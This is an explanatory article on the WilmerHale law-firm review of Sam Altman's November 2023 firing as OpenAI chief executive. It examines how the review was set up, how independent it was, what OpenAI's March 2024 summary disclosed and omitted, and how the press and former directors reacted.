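# The WilmerHale review of Sam Altman's firing at OpenAI and what was disclosed of it

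## The firing, the return and the promise of an investigation

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days it had agreed to take him back under a mostly new board, on terms that included an independent investigation of what had happened. The new directors hired WilmerHale, a large American law firm, to investigate, and on 8 March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, about 800 words long.

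People still argue over what the lawyers found because so little of it was made public. Ronan Farrow, who investigated Altman for The New Yorker with Andrew Marantz, said in a 2026 interview, *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*, that WilmerHale's findings were given only in oral briefings and that nothing but the summary had been released. Who received the briefings is also disputed. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a passage from the New Yorker article in which Altman says he believed that every director who joined after his return had received them, and an unnamed person with direct knowledge calls this a lie. Altman is still chief executive and a director, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, and the chair is Bret Taylor, one of the two directors who oversaw the review.

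### A board that answered to a mission

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its articles of incorporation say its purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, bases much of its argument on that phrase. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence, roughly, as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people.

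That kind of research needed billions of dollars of computing, more than the founders thought they could raise as a charity. So in 2019 they set up a for-profit company underneath the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) explained that investors could earn a return up to a fixed cap (100 times their money, for the first round) and that anything above the cap went to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the whole structure. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the mission came first, even if they lost their entire stake. The agreements opened with a prominent warning to that effect. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

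Altman had defended this arrangement in public. Six months before the firing, he told senators that each director had to carry out their fiduciary duties (the legal duties of someone who manages an organisation on behalf of others) in a way that furthered the mission (Altman, 2023, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*). He said the nonprofit's principal beneficiary was humanity, not OpenAI's investors. Microsoft, which had announced a new multibillion-dollar investment that January, had no seat on the board.

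OpenAI's investors could not vote out its directors, as stockholders in an ordinary company can. According to *Not for Private Gain*, the officials with power to enforce the directors' duty were the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it holds its charitable assets. The directors therefore did not need investors' consent to fire the chief executive, and apart from those two officials, hardly anyone outside the boardroom had an obvious right to hear why.

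The board had six members that November: Altman; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chairman; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner voted to remove Altman. The bylaws let a majority remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* reported that three directors had stepped down earlier in the year and that the rest had failed to agree on replacements. If those three seats had been filled, four votes would not have been a majority.

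### Five days in November

OpenAI (2023) announced the firing on Friday 17 November. The board wrote that, after "a deliberative review process", it had concluded that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It said this had hindered its ability to do its job and that it no longer had confidence in him as a leader. It gave no example of his lack of candour. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to stay on as an executive. He quit that evening. The firing surprised Microsoft and the other investors, according to Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023).

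Platformer reported that once the four directors knew they had a majority, they wanted to act before Altman found out and could organise against them. They were right that he would fight, but they had not foreseen how many employees would take his side, and they had prepared very little to tell staff.

Talks about a return began on Saturday and failed on Sunday night, when the board instead named Emmett Shear, co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, as the second interim chief executive in three days. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, promptly offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI staff who wanted to follow them, which made it much easier for staff to threaten to quit. On Monday they circulated a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (The Irish Times,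 2023) reports that 747 of 770 employees had signed by the end of the day, though other counts differ by a few names. Sutskever signed too, having apologised on social media for taking part in the firing. Some venture investors were also exploring legal measures against the board, though one who expected action within a day would not say what form it might take.

In the letter, which Black Enterprise quotes, the staff wrote that despite many requests the board had never given them "any written evidence" for its allegations. They also alleged, according to the text in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, that the directors had told senior managers that OpenAI's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". This is the staff's account of a heated conversation. If a director did say this, it was a defensible reading of the documents that every investor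 and employee had signed, but it was almost no use as an argument to 770 people who had another employer waiting for them.

Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return. It formally reinstated him on 29 November (Metz, 2023, *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO*).

### What the public knew of the reasons

The public was told very little about why Altman was fired. The board had accused him of a lack of candour without saying what about. According to Axios' *Sam Altman to return as OpenAI CEO* (2023), the board later made clear that no "malfeasance" was involved, though other accounts trace that word to an internal company memo, not a statement by the directors. Shear, who said he had checked the reasoning before accepting the job, wrote that the board had not removed Altman "over any specific disagreement on safety".

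Rumours spread in the absence of a full explanation. Reuters reported that several researchers had written to the board about a discovery that they said could threaten humanity, and other coverage tied the firing to Q*, an OpenAI model that could solve basic mathematics problems. Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left the board in 2018, posted a link to another letter, supposedly from OpenAI staff, accusing Altman and Brockman of deceit. Platformer reported that the board had received neither letter. Former directors gave fuller reasons in 2024, and witnesses later testified under oath, but in November 2023 an investigation seemed the most likely way to learn why the board had fired Altman.

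### The terms of the return

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as the third director. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats. The three directors were to choose the other members of an expanded board of up to nine. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat.

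According to Platformer, Altman's side first demanded that every director resign. By holding out for a few days, the directors kept D'Angelo's seat, got some say over who would join the new board, and secured the investigation. Farrow goes further, writing that the members who had fired Altman demanded the investigation as a condition of their own departure. The two accounts are compatible, and both rely on people who spoke to reporters privately. In its public post about the deal, OpenAI gave the three names and promised to work out the details, but did not mention an investigation.

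Both new board members already had some connection to the affair. The prior board had talked to Taylor about a seat before the firing, which is evidence against seeing him simply as Altman's candidate. But in his message to staff on 29 November, Altman thanked Taylor and Summers for having "put their lives on hold" during the crisis, and a few paragraphs later said that they and D'Angelo would oversee an independent review of it.

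Shear had proposed an investigation before the deal. The first item of his 30-day plan, posted in the early hours of Monday 20 November and printed in full by Axios, was to hire an independent investigator to look into "the entire process leading up to this point" and "generate a full report". An anonymous source told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) that this investigation, already announced, would continue under the deal.

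The agreed investigation may not have been the one Shear had planned. Shear had complained in the same post that the removal "has been handled very badly", so his plan could be read as an inquiry into the directors as much as into Altman. A source told The Day that the agreed version would cover all aspects of recent events, including Altman's role. By 29 November, Altman and Taylor were describing it in their messages to the company as "a review of the recent events" under "an independent committee of the Board". Neither message mentioned a report.

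That difference matters for judging OpenAI's later conduct. The one public promise of a full report came from Shear, who was interim chief executive for a matter of days and did not say that the public would get to read it. Platformer warned at the time that nothing guaranteed publication, though it thought there was a case for publishing at least part. Staff had a reason to expect a document, but it is harder to show that the new board ever promised them one.

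### Who the lawyers work for

A special committee is a small group of directors to whom a board assigns a single matter, usually because other directors or the company's managers have a personal stake in it. OpenAI clearly needed one, since D'Angelo could hardly judge his own vote. Such a committee usually hires an outside law firm to investigate. The lawyers collect emails and messages, interview witnesses, and tell the committee what they found and what legal trouble might follow. Large companies routinely use these outside-counsel investigations when someone accuses a senior executive of misconduct.

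The law firm's client is the company, which acts through the committee. The lawyers do not represent the executive under investigation or the accusers, and they have no duty to inform the public. They normally begin employee interviews by explaining that they represent the company, not the employee, and that the company may pass on what the employee tells them. The company decides which questions the lawyers pursue and can ask for a long written report or a short oral briefing. It usually also decides who else learns the result.

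"Independent" therefore means only that the lawyers and the directors supervising them took no part in the events and have no personal interest in the answer. They cannot compel testimony as a court or a regulator could. There is a decent case for working this way, because witnesses may talk more freely to a lawyer whose notes stay private, and a company can examine its own failings without giving future plaintiffs material for a lawsuit.

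The directors who had fired Altman obtained an investigation, but those who resigned as part of the bargain gave up any vote on its scope, form or publication. Only D'Angelo kept a seat, and the new board left him off the committee. On 8 December Taylor announced that he and Summers were the committee's members, and that they had interviewed several leading law firms and chosen two lawyers from WilmerHale.

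## How the review was set up and carried out

WilmerHale worked on the review from 8 December 2023 to 8 March 2024. Almost everything outsiders know about its methods comes from a few sentences OpenAI wrote when it published the summary.

### Choosing the lawyers

Taylor and Summers chose Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin, senior partners in WilmerHale's New York office. Taylor announced the choice in an update to the page that carried his and Altman's November messages. He wrote that the two lawyers had extensive experience and that he expected an "effective and timely review". He set no deadline and did not explain why the committee had chosen WilmerHale over the other firms.

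Sahni had been a federal prosecutor in Manhattan, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* (2023). His clients in 2023 included Caroline Ellison, who helped prosecutors convict the crypto executive Sam Bankman-Fried. In January 2024, a month into the OpenAI work, he became managing partner of the firm, which has more than a thousand lawyers.

Taylor and Summers hired WilmerHale, which had handled crises for Meta, the opioid maker Purdue Pharma and several large banks. Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering, one of the two firms that merged to form WilmerHale, had worked for the directors who investigated the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals. Both investigations ended in detailed written reports that the public could read.

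Three days before OpenAI announced that it had chosen WilmerHale, the presidents of Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania gave narrow, legalistic answers at a congressional hearing on campus antisemitism. The firm had coached both of them, and Pennsylvania's president resigned within days. The episode probably mattered little to OpenAI, except that WilmerHale, with its reputation to repair, had more to lose from an obviously lenient investigation.

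### From engagement to final briefing

OpenAI has not published its engagement letter with WilmerHale, which would usually set out what the lawyers were to examine, whom they would answer to and what they would deliver. The closest substitute is what the company said at the start and end of the review. In November Taylor listed the review among the steps that would "further stabilize" the organisation, and Altman hoped it would help make everyone confident in OpenAI's stability. In March OpenAI described the subject as the events concerning Altman's firing and the removal of Altman and Brockman from the board. It added that the lawyers had evaluated management and governance issues raised with the prior board, further issues they identified themselves, and "various corporate actions", which it did not specify.

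The wording matters because a law firm can reconstruct one week in November in detail without deciding whether Altman had misled his directors before then. Jessica Lessin, writing in The Information during the review, understood it to be about the prior board's allegation that Altman had not been candid. OpenAI's March description is broad enough to include that question, and the mention of further issues suggests that the lawyers could follow leads. Without the engagement letter, nobody outside can check how far they were free to go, and people alleged in later reporting that the scope was narrower.

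Once hired, lawyers typically tell the company to stop deleting anything relevant. They then copy the email and chat accounts of the people involved, search the copies, and read the results. WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents, or about 330 a day if its lawyers worked every day, including weekends and Christmas. A team of lawyers can read that many, but the total is a poor measure of thoroughness because a one-line email can count as a document, and OpenAI did not disclose whose accounts the lawyers searched or whether they looked at anyone's personal phone.

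Records outside the company were harder to get, since a law firm cannot force anyone to hand them over. During the crisis, for example, Microsoft's executives texted each other about who should sit on OpenAI's next board. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* describes the court filings that made those messages public. WilmerHale could have read Microsoft's copies only if Microsoft had volunteered them.

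OpenAI said that WilmerHale held "dozens" of interviews with members of the prior board, executives, advisers to the prior board and "other pertinent witnesses", but it named none of them. Altman was presumably among the executives, since it would be very odd to review his firing without talking to him, but OpenAI did not confirm that the lawyers interviewed him or say how often. The company said that many employees and both current and former directors cooperated. It did not say whether anyone had refused, or whether the lawyers had sought out people who left OpenAI before the firing.

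The review is stronger because WilmerHale interviewed the prior board's members and advisers. If it had relied on the company's remaining executives, it would have heard mostly from people who had signed the letter demanding Altman's return.

WilmerHale briefed the Special Committee several times on its progress and conclusions. Interim briefings are ordinary practice and let the client approve more interviews or ask the lawyers to look into something unexpected. They also let the client influence the review before its conclusions are final. OpenAI wrote that the committee had given the lawyers the resources and authority for a comprehensive review. It did not publish the dates of the briefings or say what Taylor and Summers asked for in them.

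In December 2023 Bloomberg Law called it a key question whether WilmerHale would write a report. Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, told the publication that boards like law-firm investigations because attorney-client privilege protects the problems they uncover, and that publishing the findings is generally not in a company's interest. Some companies publish anyway, as with the civil rights audit of Starbucks that the law firm Covington & Burling published after accusations of racial bias at the chain. OpenAI's March announcement mentions briefings, findings and a summary, but no written report by WilmerHale.

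### How independent it was

Neither Taylor nor Summers had been on the board that fired Altman. Altman had no seat on the new board, so he could not vote on the committee's recommendations. Taylor had experience of a board under pressure because he had chaired Twitter's before Elon Musk took over the company.

There is further evidence that Taylor saw the post as temporary. On the day OpenAI formally reinstated Altman, Taylor (2023) wrote on social media that he already had "a full plate of commitments" and intended to step away once the board finished its transitional tasks. A chair who expects to leave soon has little reason to seek the chief executive's favor. Taylor stayed and still chairs the board, but that does not show that he expected to stay during the review.

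According to GeekWire, Altman proposed a three-person board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with himself restored as chief executive. The trouble is that he therefore helped pick Taylor and Summers, who would oversee an investigation of him. The prior board also had to accept the names, and it had independently considered Taylor before the firing, but it was negotiating while nearly the whole staff threatened to leave.

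Taylor also had a business connection to OpenAI. WABE's *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* noted that his new startup, Sierra, ran an AI chatbot that relied in part on OpenAI's technology. D'Angelo's Quora did the same, though D'Angelo was not on the committee. Taylor's tie seems fairly weak, because Sierra needed good models from OpenAI whoever ran it, and a founder in his position might have worried more about instability than about Altman personally.

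A more serious objection is that Altman remained chief executive during the review. Companies sometimes put an executive on leave while lawyers investigate, but OpenAI could hardly have done that in December 2023, having just reinstated Altman to keep its staff. According to Lessin's article in The Information, he was trying to raise billions of dollars for a venture to build chips and data centres, had shown off Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and was overseeing work on a search engine and on software that could operate a user's computer. He was also still the main owner of OpenAI's venture fund.

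Employees who spoke to WilmerHale knew that OpenAI could learn what they told its lawyers, and they were talking about Altman, who was running the company and would quite likely continue to. Some may have spoken freely anyway, and many staff sincerely wanted Altman back, but anyone with a damaging story had to weigh the risk to their career. OpenAI did not announce an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors until 8 March, the day it announced that the review was complete.

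Taylor and Summers also had very little room to act on bad news. Firing Altman in November had nearly led most of the staff to leave. By February OpenAI had completed a tender offer, a sale in which investors buy existing shares, at a valuation of more than $80 billion. If WilmerHale had reported damning findings, the committee would have had to choose between keeping Altman anyway and risking a staff walkout. The committee eventually recommended that the full board endorse the 21 November decision to rehire Altman and Brockman, which was part of the same deal that had put Taylor and Summers on the board.

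Simon Gaugush, a former federal prosecutor, told Bloomberg Law in December that the investigation "feels more like a showpiece", meant to reassure investors and the employees whom the firing had unsettled. James Park, who teaches corporate governance at UCLA, thought WilmerHale's work would help the new board make credible decisions. Both can be right, because experienced lawyers can establish facts honestly even for a client that badly needs a reassuring answer. But the committee's confidence in Altman is weaker evidence about his conduct than the lawyers' factual findings would be, because the committee had strong reasons to keep him whatever the lawyers found.

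### The SEC inquiry

In late February 2024, while WilmerHale's review was under way, The Wall Street Journal reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US agency that enforces securities law, was investigating whether OpenAI's investors had been misled. According to ABI's version of the report, *SEC Investigating Whether OpenAI Investors Were Misled*, the agency had sent OpenAI a subpoena in December and was seeking records from current and former officials and directors. Officials in the SEC's New York office were examining Altman's internal communications and had asked some senior people at OpenAI to preserve documents.

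When OpenAI's board fired Altman, it said he had not been consistently candid with it, and a regulator might naturally wonder whether he had been candid with investors. Some of the Journal's sources called the SEC's inquiry a predictable response to the board's statement. One said that the SEC had not pointed to any specific statement by Altman as misleading. OpenAI was not exempt as a private company, because the ban on misleading investors also applies to private fundraising, as the fuller text at OODA Loop explains.

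The SEC inquiry gave OpenAI a practical reason for caution about putting the review's findings in writing. A regulator or an investor's lawyer might later obtain a document that criticised the chief executive. Privilege may protect such a document, but lawyers can dispute privilege for years, and an oral briefing leaves less to dispute. Whether this influenced Taylor and Summers is unknown, but a preference for secrecy in early 2024 need not have come from a wish to protect Altman.

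The outcome of the SEC inquiry is also unknown. Neither the agency nor OpenAI appears to have announced one. The SEC often closes investigations without accusing anyone, and it may have done so here.

### Waiting for the result

OpenAI disclosed almost nothing while the lawyers worked. In December a spokeswoman for Taylor told Bloomberg Law that she had nothing to offer on the investigation, and WilmerHale declined to comment. Lessin's article "So Where's That New OpenAI Board?" suggested it was time to check on the promised board and review. Around the end of February The New York Times reported that WilmerHale could present its findings as early as the following month, and GZERO Media also expected them soon.

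Three months after the firing, journalists were still guessing what the board had meant by its one stated reason. GZERO Media guessed, without offering evidence, that the alleged deceit was related to Altman's plans for a chip venture, and hoped that the lawyers or the SEC would finally explain the firing.

Shortly before the review ended, The New York Times reported that Mira Murati had brought the prior board questions about Altman's management, and that she and Sutskever were both major sources of the information behind the firing. Murati was by then chief technology officer again, after a few days as interim chief executive. She strongly denied the report, according to the blog post *OpenAI: The Board Expands*. The post also suggests that at least one former director leaked the story ahead of the findings, though this is only a guess. The episode shows how exposed a witness could be,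 since Murati was still working for Altman when a newspaper named her as someone who had helped get him fired.

Whether the review would be published remained uncertain to the end. Park had warned in December that secrecy could make OpenAI look as if it had something to hide, particularly while regulators were examining its partnership with Microsoft. *An OA update*, a forum post from the last days of the review, assumed that a full report existed and gave 85 per cent odds that OpenAI would not release it. The post also put the chance that Altman would still be chief executive on 1 June at 85 per cent, and that he would be on the new board at 60 per cent.

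## What the March 2024 summary says and leaves out

Altman rejoined OpenAI's board on 8 March 2024, the day the company announced that WilmerHale had finished its review. OpenAI published roughly 800 words, about half of them on new directors, new policies and thanks. Nearly all the findings are in one paragraph of about 170 words.

That paragraph is OpenAI's account of what its lawyers concluded. No lawyer's name appears on it, and OpenAI quoted none of them. WilmerHale is unlikely to have let a client attribute to it findings it had not made, so what the paragraph says is probably accurate. But OpenAI chose which findings to publish and how much to explain.

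### The loss of trust

WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust between the prior board and Altman "precipitated" the firing. On its own, this finding adds little, because the directors had already said in November that they no longer had confidence in Altman, and the firing itself suggested as much. OpenAI did not disclose what had caused the breakdown, which is what people wanted to know.

The summary's closest thing to a clue is the finding that the directors expected the firing to ease "internal management challenges". OpenAI did not explain what the challenges were, who had raised them, or whether the lawyers thought they were real. They may have included what Murati reportedly told directors. According to sources in a New York Times article quoted by thezvi, she said that Altman charmed executives into backing his decisions and undermined those who resisted. Murati denied approaching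 the board but confirmed that individual directors had asked her for feedback about Altman and that she had given it, describing it as "all feedback Sam already knew".

The published findings don't explain why the prior board removed Brockman as a director and chairman, although WilmerHale was hired to examine that decision too. The written summary mentions a breakdown in trust only with Altman, but Taylor told reporters that it had been with "Sam and Greg", according to the Los Angeles Times (2024).

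### What did not cause the firing

OpenAI was much more definite about the reasons it ruled out. According to WilmerHale, the board did not fire Altman because it was worried about how safe or secure OpenAI's products were, how fast the company was developing them, the state of its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and business partners.

This finding ruled out the most dramatic theories from November. Semafor's *Sam Altman reinstated to OpenAI board* (2024) presented it as a response to the theory, popular on social media, that the directors had fired Altman to stop a dangerous algorithm from getting loose. The finding also agrees with what Shear wrote on becoming interim chief executive. WilmerHale was better placed to judge the directors' motives, because it had interviews and documents, than reporters relying on anonymous sources over a chaotic weekend.

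A finding about why four directors fired Altman does not show that OpenAI's products were safe or that its investors had been told the truth, and OpenAI did not claim that it did. The Washington Post blurred this distinction in a passage that thezvi quotes, reporting that WilmerHale "did not find any problems" with product safety, finances or statements to investors. The SEC was still examining the statements to investors.

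Taylor may have encouraged the confusion. The Post reports that he said on the press call that the lawyers found no evidence of financial or safety wrongdoing, which goes well beyond the summary. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* reports him staying closer to the summary, saying that such concerns had not driven the decision and that it was "simply a breakdown in trust between the board and Mr. Altman". The Post's version looks like a loose paraphrase, though it is hard to be sure without a transcript.

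Fried and Reiter (2026) still think safety played a part. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, they write that the directors were apparently motivated in part by Altman's haste and lack of openness in commercialising products, which could have created safety risks. They rely mostly on press reports from the days after the firing, which are weaker evidence than interviews with the directors. They also quote a memo in which the directors told staff that removing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI", a mission in which safety plays a large part.

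The memo can be reconciled with WilmerHale's finding. *Sam Altman returns to OpenAI's board* (Axios, 2024) cites people familiar with the old board's thinking, who said its concerns were about Altman and not the technology, but that it saw ensuring safe development as a big part of its role. A director with that view might have no complaint about any particular product and still think it dangerous to depend on a chief executive whose word they doubted. That could be both a safety concern and a loss of trust, but OpenAI's text uses the word "instead" to present the two as alternatives.

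### An accurate statement of reasons

WilmerHale also examined the prior board's announcement of 17 November and concluded that it "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". This is probably the most surprising line in the summary, because the announcement accused Altman of not being consistently candid. With Altman back in charge, OpenAI was confirming that the directors had given their real reason for firing him.

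OpenAI did not confirm the accusation that Altman had lacked candor. An accurate account of the directors' rationale shows what they concluded, but they could have been wrong. OpenAI also did not say that Altman had been candid, which it would naturally have published if the lawyers had found it. That omission is weak evidence, though, because lawyers are usually reluctant to vouch for anyone's honesty.

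Taylor said on the press call that the review had concluded that the directors "acted in good faith", a phrase that does not appear in the written findings. If so, they believed what they wrote about Altman, which makes it hard to argue that they invented the charge.

### A hurried decision

WilmerHale found that the prior board fired Altman on an "abridged timeframe", without giving key stakeholders advance notice, conducting a full inquiry or letting him respond to its concerns.

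The finding that there was no full inquiry seems to conflict with the finding that OpenAI's announcement was accurate, since the announcement said the firing followed "a deliberative review process". OpenAI did not explain how both could be true. Perhaps the directors discussed Altman among themselves for some time and sounded out a few executives, but never collected evidence systematically or put it to him. Murati's account of directors asking her for feedback fits this explanation.

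The summary also gave no reason for the board's hurry. If Platformer was right that the directors feared Altman would organise against them, they had a motive for keeping quiet. WilmerHale found that they did not expect the firing to destabilise the company. In thezvi's view, this was a massive error, because Altman was known for winning such fights and, with no equity in OpenAI, would lose nothing if it collapsed. But thezvi also pointed out that chief executives very rarely fight a firing as Altman did, citing the removals at Uber and WeWork for comparison.

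None of this settles whether Altman deserved to be fired. A proper hearing might have cleared up a misunderstanding, or confirmed the directors' suspicions and given them a much better case to present to the staff.

### Conduct that "did not mandate removal"

The last finding is that the prior board "acted within its broad discretion" when it fired Altman, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

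The part about discretion sets a very low bar. Under the bylaws attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's attorney general, officers served "at the pleasure of the Board". Subject to any employment contract, the board could remove them "with or without cause". OpenAI may have amended those bylaws before 2023, but if the clause was still in force, the directors needed no reason at all. (It has since become harder to remove the chief executive. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman show that it now takes two-thirds of the for-profit company's non-employee directors.)

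Rimon Law, summarising an article by the lawyer Mark Franco, states the usual view that nonprofit boards have broad discretion over their executives but should support decisions about them with due diligence. WilmerHale apparently thought the prior board had the discretion to fire Altman but did too little diligence before doing so.

Altman's conduct may have required his removal, meaning that no responsible board could have kept him. It may have permitted removal, meaning that sensible boards could disagree about whether to fire him. Or it may have given no grounds for removal.

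The published findings do little to separate these, as an invented case shows. A chief executive tells the directors that a supplier contract is still under negotiation, when he signed it a week earlier. The directors find out, decide they can no longer rely on what he tells them, and fire him the next day without asking for an explanation. They announce that he was not candid with them. The company then hires lawyers to find out what happened.

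Suppose the lawyers found that he hid the signature because the supplier had bribed him. The directors could not responsibly have kept him, so his conduct required removal. Suppose instead that there was no bribe, and he lied to avoid an argument with a director who disliked the supplier. Some boards would fire him for that and others would give him a stern warning, so his conduct permitted removal but did not require it. Finally, suppose he mixed up two contracts. He told no lie, and the directors would have learned this if they had asked him.

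The findings OpenAI published do not establish whether Altman lied. The lawyers found that trust had broken down, that the announcement accurately recounted the directors' reasons, and that the directors had not been worried about product safety or the company's finances. They also found that the directors acted within their discretion, but quickly and without a full inquiry or a hearing, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The lawyers could have written all of this whether he lied to avoid an argument or made an innocent mistake. The announcement would be accurate in either case, because the directors did believe that he had not been candid. The last finding does rule out something like a bribe.

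WilmerHale found that Altman's conduct did not require the board to fire him. That leaves open whether he gave the directors a good reason to fire him, or any reason at all.

The meaning of WilmerHale's finding also depends on what "mandate" means, and OpenAI named no standard. In a strict legal sense, conduct might mandate removal only if directors would breach their own duties by keeping the executive. Fraud would probably meet that standard, but habitual evasiveness probably would not. Many people would use a lower standard. In thezvi's view, a chief executive who lies to the board in order to subvert it must go, "full stop", and thezvi still believed after the summary came out that Altman had done this. By that standard, the finding implies that Altman told no such lie or that the lawyers failed to establish it. By the stricter legal standard, WilmerHale could have reached the same finding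 even if it had established that he lied.

The finding counts somewhat in Altman's favour. According to OpenAI, the lawyers found nothing that obliged the board to remove him, which was useful to know after months of speculation that he had done something far worse.

The table sets the main questions that people were asking in March 2024 against what OpenAI published.

| Question | Answer in the summary |
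|---|---|
| Why did the directors lose trust in Altman? | None, apart from a mention of "internal management challenges" |
| Did they state their real reasons in November? | Yes |
| Was Altman in fact less than candid with them? | None |
| Did worries about safety or finances drive the decision? | No |
| Were OpenAI's safety practices and investor statements sound? | None |
| Did Altman get a chance to respond? | No |
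| Did the directors have the power to fire him? | Yes |
| Did his conduct justify firing him? | It did not require it; no answer on whether it justified it |
| Why did Brockman lose his board seat? | None |

### Whose confidence?

OpenAI's directors declared "full confidence" in Altman and Brockman, and the company did not attribute that view to WilmerHale. The Special Committee expressed it first, and the board followed its recommendation, "based on the record developed by WilmerHale". Taylor said, "We have unanimously concluded that Sam and Greg are the right leaders for OpenAI."

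Unless the newly elected directors had already taken their seats, that board had three members. Two of them, Taylor and Summers, made up the Special Committee and were in effect accepting their own advice. D'Angelo's agreement is more interesting because he had voted to fire Altman in November. The findings may have changed his mind, or he may have thought a second firing would wreck the company regardless of the findings.

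Either would be a legitimate basis for a director's vote. The board could consistently have believed that Altman had misled his directors and that he was still the right person for the job. Its confidence in him is therefore a judgement about OpenAI's future, and it can't supply what is missing from the findings about the past.

### New directors and new rules

Brockman did not get his seat back, but three other people joined the board with Altman. Sue Desmond-Hellmann was a physician who had worked on gene-targeted cancer drugs at the biotechnology company Genentech and had been chief executive of the Gates Foundation. Nicole Seligman had been Sony's general counsel and, before that, one of President Bill Clinton's lawyers. Fidji Simo ran the grocery delivery company Instacart and had previously headed the Facebook app. OpenAI (2024) emphasised their experience leading global organisations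 and dealing with regulators.

This gave OpenAI a board of seven, of whom only D'Angelo had voted to remove Altman. Thezvi thought the new directors had the stature the prior board lacked and no known strong ties to Altman, which might matter in another crisis. But none of them had a technical background in AI or any known views on its risks, and without Sutskever and Brockman the board had hardly anyone who could check Altman's technical claims. Thezvi expected the new directors, as busy outsiders, to let Altman run the company day to day with little interference.

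The board also adopted new corporate governance guidelines, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, set up the anonymous whistleblower hotline and created more committees, including one for mission and strategy. Reuters' *Sam Altman will return to OpenAI's board with three new directors* (2024) noted that the board gave few details. The exact terms of the conflict-of-interest policy mattered because Altman had invested in many other companies, but OpenAI did not say whether he had to sell any investments or stay out of particular decisions. It also did not explain who would read the hotline reports, which mattered to any employee considering a complaint about a chief executive who was once again a director.

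Readers cannot infer from these measures what the lawyers found, because OpenAI published no recommendations from WilmerHale and did not connect any of the changes to a finding. The company may have tightened its conflict-of-interest policy because the investigation uncovered a conflict, or because directors used to large corporations wanted to replace a thin policy left over from its days as a small research lab. Taylor told reporters that the board was "not done enhancing the governance of this organization" and would keep adding members.

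### First reactions

Altman and Taylor took questions together on a short video call. "I'm pleased this whole thing is over," Altman said. He complained about "people with an agenda" who had leaked information, and thanked Taylor, Summers and WilmerHale for their thoroughness.

Altman also apologised in a post on X the same day, writing that he had believed a former board member was harming OpenAI and should have handled the situation "with more grace and care". He did not name the person, but Semafor noted that he had fallen out with Toner, and thezvi took the apology to be about her. The summary, by contrast, mentions no dispute with any individual director. A clash with a member of the board that later fired him may well have contributed to the breakdown in trust.

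Much of the press reported that the review had cleared Altman. Semafor wrote that the investigation had "found no wrongdoing". The Information reported that, according to the board, it had "exonerated" him, a word that does not appear in OpenAI's announcement. Gerut (2024), in Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, went further and wrote that WilmerHale had found that the board should not have fired Altman, when the firm had found only that the board did not have to fire him. The headline of Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) also overstates the finding, but the article's first sentence correctly says that the review cleared Altman of wrongdoing "that would have mandated being fired".

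9to5Mac's *Sam Altman officially rejoins the OpenAI board after internal review* (2024) noted that OpenAI had ruled out several theories without giving the reason for the loss of trust, and called the cause of the firing an unsolved mystery. Gerut made a similar complaint, despite reading more into the verdict on Altman than was justified.

The harshest early verdict came from thezvi, under the heading "The Investigation Probably Was Not Real". The argument rested largely on a Washington Post report in which someone WilmerHale had interviewed said the firm offered no way to share information confidentially. To thezvi, this meant that the new board was not very interested in finding wrongdoing by Altman. Axios reported that Altman's critics had also worried about confidentiality during the review, especially for current employees who might fear reprisals.

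That conclusion seems too strong. The Post got the detail from one unnamed person, and a company's lawyers often cannot promise to keep what a witness says secret from their own client. But they can agree to withhold witnesses' names from the directors or set up an anonymous channel, and OpenAI mentioned neither. The criticism therefore gives reason to doubt how much WilmerHale could have learned from people who still worked for Altman. It is weak evidence that Taylor and Summers wanted the lawyers to find nothing, and that motive is hard to reconcile with the published finding that the prior board's damaging statement about Altman accurately described its reasons.

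Some outlets assumed OpenAI was withholding a full report, though its announcement mentioned only the summary. The company told Axios it would reveal nothing about the investigation beyond the blog post. Toner and McCauley responded the same day with a short statement about what they had told the investigators.

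## What former directors said in 2024 and how the new board answered

In their statement of 8 March 2024, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley said they hoped the new board would hold OpenAI to its mission. According to the Associated Press, they also said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". They did not accuse anyone by name. OpenAI's summary mentions only a loss of trust, although two of the four directors who fired Altman had evidently talked to WilmerHale about deception.

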